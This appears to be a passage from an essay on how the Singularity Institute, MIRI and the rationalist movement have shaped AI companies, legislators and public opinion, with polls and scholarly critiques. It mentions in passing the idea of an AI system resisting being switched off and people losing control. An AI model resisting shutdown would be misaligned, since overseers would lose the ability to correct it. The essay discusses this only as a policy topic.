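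AI companies have benefited more from hiring rationalists, members of the community that formed around Yudkowsky's essays and LessWrong, than from MIRI's theorems. The New York Times reports that rationalists and effective altruists, who try to do the most good per dollar, have together put hundreds of millions of dollars into AI companies, laboratories and think tanks. It also reports that rationalist philosophy has influenced Legg, Amodei and Paul Christiano. Christiano was by then leading safety work at the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

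Training programmes bring new recruits into AI safety. Sonia Joseph, an AI researcher at McGill University and Meta, spent a summer in a programme called MATS at Lighthaven, the rationalists' property in Berkeley. She told the newspaper that such programmes are a more important way into the field than academia. Senior researchers at companies such as Anthropic often choose the participants. Joseph had found the rationalist community at 14 through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, which he wrote to teach people to reason well.

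But having people in a company doesn't give a movement control of it. In November 2023 members of OpenAI's board, some with ties to these two movements, removed Altman as chief executive, saying they couldn't trust him to build AI for the benefit of humanity. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within a week. The board had the legal power to act on the movements' worries, but employees, investors and Microsoft had enough power to reverse its decision.

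### What governments heard

When Altman testified before a Senate committee on 16 May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 line about the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs. The Singularity Institute and its successors had been working for 23 years, yet a well-informed senator could still mistake their central claim for a remark about unemployment.

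Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it. The center's list of signatories also includes Anthropic's president, Google DeepMind's chief operating officer, a co-founder of Musk's xAI, the climate writer Bill McKibben and a former UN disarmament chief.

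The statement had an effect much faster than anything MIRI had published. Fisher and Severini report that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, responded within two weeks with proposals for the global governance of AI, and told governments that "we must take those warnings seriously". They complain that he treated the statement as the settled view of experts, who disagreed about the danger and about whether AGI was coming at all. The complaint is fair, but Guterres had probably noticed that the people selling AI were saying it might kill everyone.

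Scepticism about AGI persisted. In 2024 Helen Toner, one of the directors who had removed Altman, told Congress that policy discussions often treated AGI as either a pipe dream or a marketing ploy, while engineers at the big companies were seriously trying to build it. Blumenthal's views changed considerably. In September 2025 he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would require developers to submit their most advanced systems for government testing, including for the risk that people lose control of them.

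Progress in AI, more than the singularity organisations, explains why legislators took up the subject when they did. They had ignored twenty years of essays, but held hearings within months of OpenAI releasing ChatGPT in November 2022. They would surely have done so even if MIRI had never existed, because a machine that writes students' homework and lawyers' briefs was reason enough. Progress alone explains less well what they discussed. On their own, politicians raised jobs, fraud, copyright and bias, as Blumenthal did. The idea that a system might resist being switched off, and that this could end in extinction, came to them from a tradition that runs through Vinge, Yudkowsky and Bostrom, even when they heard it from Altman or Hinton.

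The influence has also been easy to reverse. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and that July his administration published an AI plan called *Winning the Race*. The title expresses the opposite of what MIRI wants, but the plan is also based on the assumption that AI will be enormously powerful. People who want to build AGI before China does have accepted that part of the movement's argument.

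No government has adopted a worldwide halt. Within the industry, Amodei came closest to supporting one in his September 2026 essay, but he asked only for a slower pace. Recent events gave him enough reason to do so even if he had never read Yudkowsky, though he had been discussing these ideas since at least 2015, when he commented on Altman's drafts.

### The book and the polls

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a *New York Times* bestseller in September 2025. Most reviewers took the danger seriously but disputed that it was certain. The documentary *The AI Doc* brought the argument to cinemas in 2026 through interviews with people who fear AGI and people who are building it.

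Michael Vassar, the Singularity Institute's former president, says the book exists because he and Yudkowsky found that ordinary people respond to the argument more sensibly than the educated elite do. He said cab drivers and shop workers felt strongly that humanity shouldn't make itself extinct, while elites wondered whether extinction was just the nature of things. He made these comments in a recorded conversation with Cade Metz, who had written the *New York Times* article on the rationalists. Davis, a writer in the same community, posted the conversation on LessWrong. Vassar was less impressed by the book's publicity, and thought the news was mainly that somebody had advertised it beside a highway in San Francisco.

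Opinion polls partly support Vassar, but their results depend heavily on the question asked. The Pew Research Center has asked Americans for several years how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel. YouGov, a polling company, has asked directly about extinction. The Future of Life Institute commissioned its own survey just before it published its statement on superintelligence.

| Pollster and date | What Americans were asked | Result |
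|---|---|---|
| Pew, November 2021 | Whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited, more concerned or equally both | 37% more concerned than excited |
| Pew, December 2022 | The same | 38% |
| Pew, August 2023 | The same | 52% |
| Pew, June 2025 | The same | 50% |
| YouGov, April 2023 | How concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
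| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | When, if ever, anyone should develop superhuman AI | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |

Pew's question doesn't mention superintelligence, so someone who dislikes automated customer service can give the same answer as someone who expects AI to kill them. But the wording stays the same, so the answers can be compared over time. Concern was flat until December 2022, had jumped by 14 points by the following August, and then stopped rising. ChatGPT was released at the start of that period, but the pause letter, Yudkowsky's article in *Time* and the extinction statement also fell within it, so the figures can't separate the effect of the product from that of the warnings. The jump came before MIRI made public outreach its priority in 2024, and well before the book.

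People say they are concerned about many things when a pollster names them, so the 46 per cent in the YouGov poll is less startling than it looks. The 64 per cent comes from a campaigning organisation and combines two answers of very different strength. "Not until it is proven safe" is also easy to agree with, since it requires no sacrifice and hardly anyone favours unproven superhuman machines. Pollsters would learn more by asking whether people would accept a halt if it meant slower medical progress or a risk of China getting ahead. Public sympathy for caution seems real, but these polls don't show whether people would vote on it ahead of prices or immigration.

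### When company leaders say the Singularity has begun

In July 2026 Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity", and added that he had been waiting for it his whole life. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that Musk had been saying the same since January. Hassabis, who spoke at the Summit sixteen years earlier, says humanity is in the "foothills of the singularity". Amodei prefers the term "the AI exponential". According to Fortune (2026), their comments drew new attention to a word that people once associated mostly with science fiction.

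These organisations can fairly claim the word "singularity". MIRI gave it up in 2013 because of its associations, and some of the richest people in the world have since made it part of their everyday vocabulary. But these leaders use a fairly weak version of the idea. Axios defines the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution, and adds that people still choose the research goals, check the results and run the computers. That definition is close to the core claim of the intelligence-explosion school, but the leaders' remarks provide no evidence for Yudkowsky's strong claim of a chain reaction. Their confident predictions on podcasts also conflict with Vinge's idea of an event horizon, beyond which nobody should be confident about what comes next.

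In 2000 Yudkowsky wanted to build a "seed AI" that would improve itself, and broadly similar projects now have much more funding. Richard Socher's Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to build self-improving AI. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 with several colleagues to start Discovery Loop, which plans to automate machine learning research and to use the system first on its own designs.

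It isn't clear that he influenced this, though. I. J. Good had already published the mechanism in the 1960s, and engineers who automate other people's work will eventually try to automate their own. Claiming to be close to the Singularity also helps a company raise money, which is a reason to give less weight to the announcements, whoever inspired them.

### What scholars object to

Several academic critics think this influence has been harmful. They argue that the movement's assumptions do damage whether the people who share them are hopeful about AGI or afraid of it. The best-known version of this argument is in a 2024 paper by Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who used to work on ethics at Google, and Émile Torres. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that the far future should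 count heavily in present decisions). They argue that these movements share members, funders and a picture of utopia, and that they inherited the hope of improving the human stock from twentieth-century eugenics.

Gebru and Torres also make a practical argument that doesn't depend on the history. Engineers test a bridge or a drug against its stated purpose. A system meant to do everything has none, so nobody can say what a complete test would be. Gebru and Torres conclude that people should build AI for specific, well-defined tasks. MIRI could accept nearly all of this argument. Although they are fierce critics of Yudkowsky, Gebru and Torres agree with him that nobody should build AGI.

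The shared roots are well documented. Many of the same people were associated with the Extropy Institute, the WTA, the Singularity Institute and Oxford, and the New York Times mentions complaints about an interest in eugenics and race science among rationalists and effective altruists. The acronym is less useful for predicting what anyone wants, because it covers people on both sides of the main dispute, including Max More, who opposes most restrictions, and Yudkowsky, who would support bombing data centres to enforce one.

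*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that AGI attracts investment through "deep hype", the promise to transform civilisation at some vague future date. This promise is almost impossible to check, so it can keep attracting money for decades, whereas ordinary hype promises something soon and ends in disappointment when the product is late. Deep hype suits venture capitalists, who bet on things that don't exist yet. Warnings of extinction strengthen it, because an investor who says he is protecting humanity can present an extreme gamble as a moral duty and himself as the right person to make it, with no need for voters or regulators.

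This describes some of the industry's behaviour accurately, and Altman's 2015 email is a good example. The point about verification is weaker now. A promise about 2045 is hard to check, but Kurzweil predicts human-level AI by 2029, and AI companies now publish results on tests that outsiders run. The paper's argument also fits MIRI poorly, because MIRI wants the investment to stop, and people who promote a product to sell it don't usually ask governments to ban it.

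Fisher and Severini are more even-handed. They argue that "transformationalists", their term for people who expect AGI to transform society, disagree with sceptics mainly about history and how technology develops, so knowing how neural networks work doesn't make someone an authority. They cite Hinton, who attributes some of his worry about AI to being "mildly depressed", and the investor Marc Andreessen, who divides the pessimists into naive ideologues and opportunists hoping that regulation will protect their companies from competitors. They conclude that governments should listen to a wider range of experts. That seems sensible, provided that the range still includes people who can explain what AI systems do.

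Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, objects that writers on superintelligence treat the danger as a technical problem when it is also a political one. His thought experiment assumes that engineers have solved alignment and that AI does exactly what the market rewards. Firms that keep more of their earnings grow faster, so competition favours them. In simplified form, what they keep is

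retained earnings = output − wages − payments to investors − wear on machines − taxes.

A firm with an output of 100 that pays 60 in wages, 10 to investors, 15 to replace worn-out machines and 5 in tax keeps 10. A rival that paid its investors nothing would keep 20 and could expand twice as fast. If nothing restrains this competition, payments to investors fall to nothing, and wages fall to the minimum that keeps people alive and working, or to nothing if machines are cheaper. The economy grows enormously, but hardly anyone benefits, not even the rich. Pueyo finds some hope in the rich losing out too, because it gives powerful people a selfish reason to support reform.

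The weak point in Pueyo's argument is that investors own firms and would normally object to never being paid. He expects firms without effective owners to outcompete the rest, but that could take a long time, and governments could prevent it by changing the law. He is right, though, that an AI with exactly the goals its makers intended could still ruin most people if those goals were bad. His complaint about the literature was fairer in 2018 than it is now. MIRI spends much of its effort on treaties, Hughes has always wanted democratic control, and Goertzel worries constantly about who will own AGI.

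### Whether an idea's origins matter

The oldest academic criticism of singularity futurism is that it is a religion. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that Moravec and Kurzweil had reproduced the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which a corrupt world ends and the faithful live on in perfected bodies. Kurzweil has somewhat encouraged the comparison, answering "Not yet" when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists.

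The New York Times applied the idea to the rationalists, who meet on Tuesdays to read Yudkowsky's essays and gather each December to sing about the fate of the world. Greg Epstein, a Harvard chaplain who has written a book on technology as a religion, told the newspaper that it wouldn't take much more to make the movement a cult. He said cultish religions get people to ignore present problems for the sake of a fantastical future.

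Davis replied in a series of emails to Metz, who wrote the article. He didn't deny the resemblance. At 17 he had written in his diary that dreams of a technological utopia were a lot like religious stories of salvation, except more plausible. But he objected to sorting beliefs by the kind of story they remind people of. People who worry about AI group it with global warming and asteroid strikes, as something that will or won't happen regardless of how anyone feels about it. Neither the songs nor past prophecies of the end of the world affect whether an intelligence explosion is possible.

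Davis is right about the logic, which applies to an idea's eugenic ancestry as much as to its religious one. He also reasonably asks why, if the appeal were religious, Yudkowsky won the following rather than Kurzweil, who offers immortality. Davis thinks it was because Yudkowsky's essays on probability and evidence were credible to people who already thought in scientific terms.

Vassar offers a less flattering explanation in the same conversation. He thinks that Kurzweil's implausible-sounding predictions have come true and that Yudkowsky has no similar record, but that Yudkowsky's reputation has grown faster because audiences for apocalyptic warnings reward the warnings more than their accuracy. Vassar used to run Yudkowsky's institute, so he isn't a hostile outsider. If he is right, the attention the movement has received is almost no evidence that its warnings are correct.

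Most voters and ministers can't judge the argument themselves and have to rely on other people's opinions, so it matters where those opinions came from. When 100 prominent people sign a statement about extinction, their agreement is much stronger evidence if each reached the conclusion separately than if 60 got it from the same book and the other 40 from friends who had read it. The 2023 signatories fall somewhere in between. Bostrom's influence on Altman is documented, while Hinton said he became alarmed when he saw what the new language models could do.
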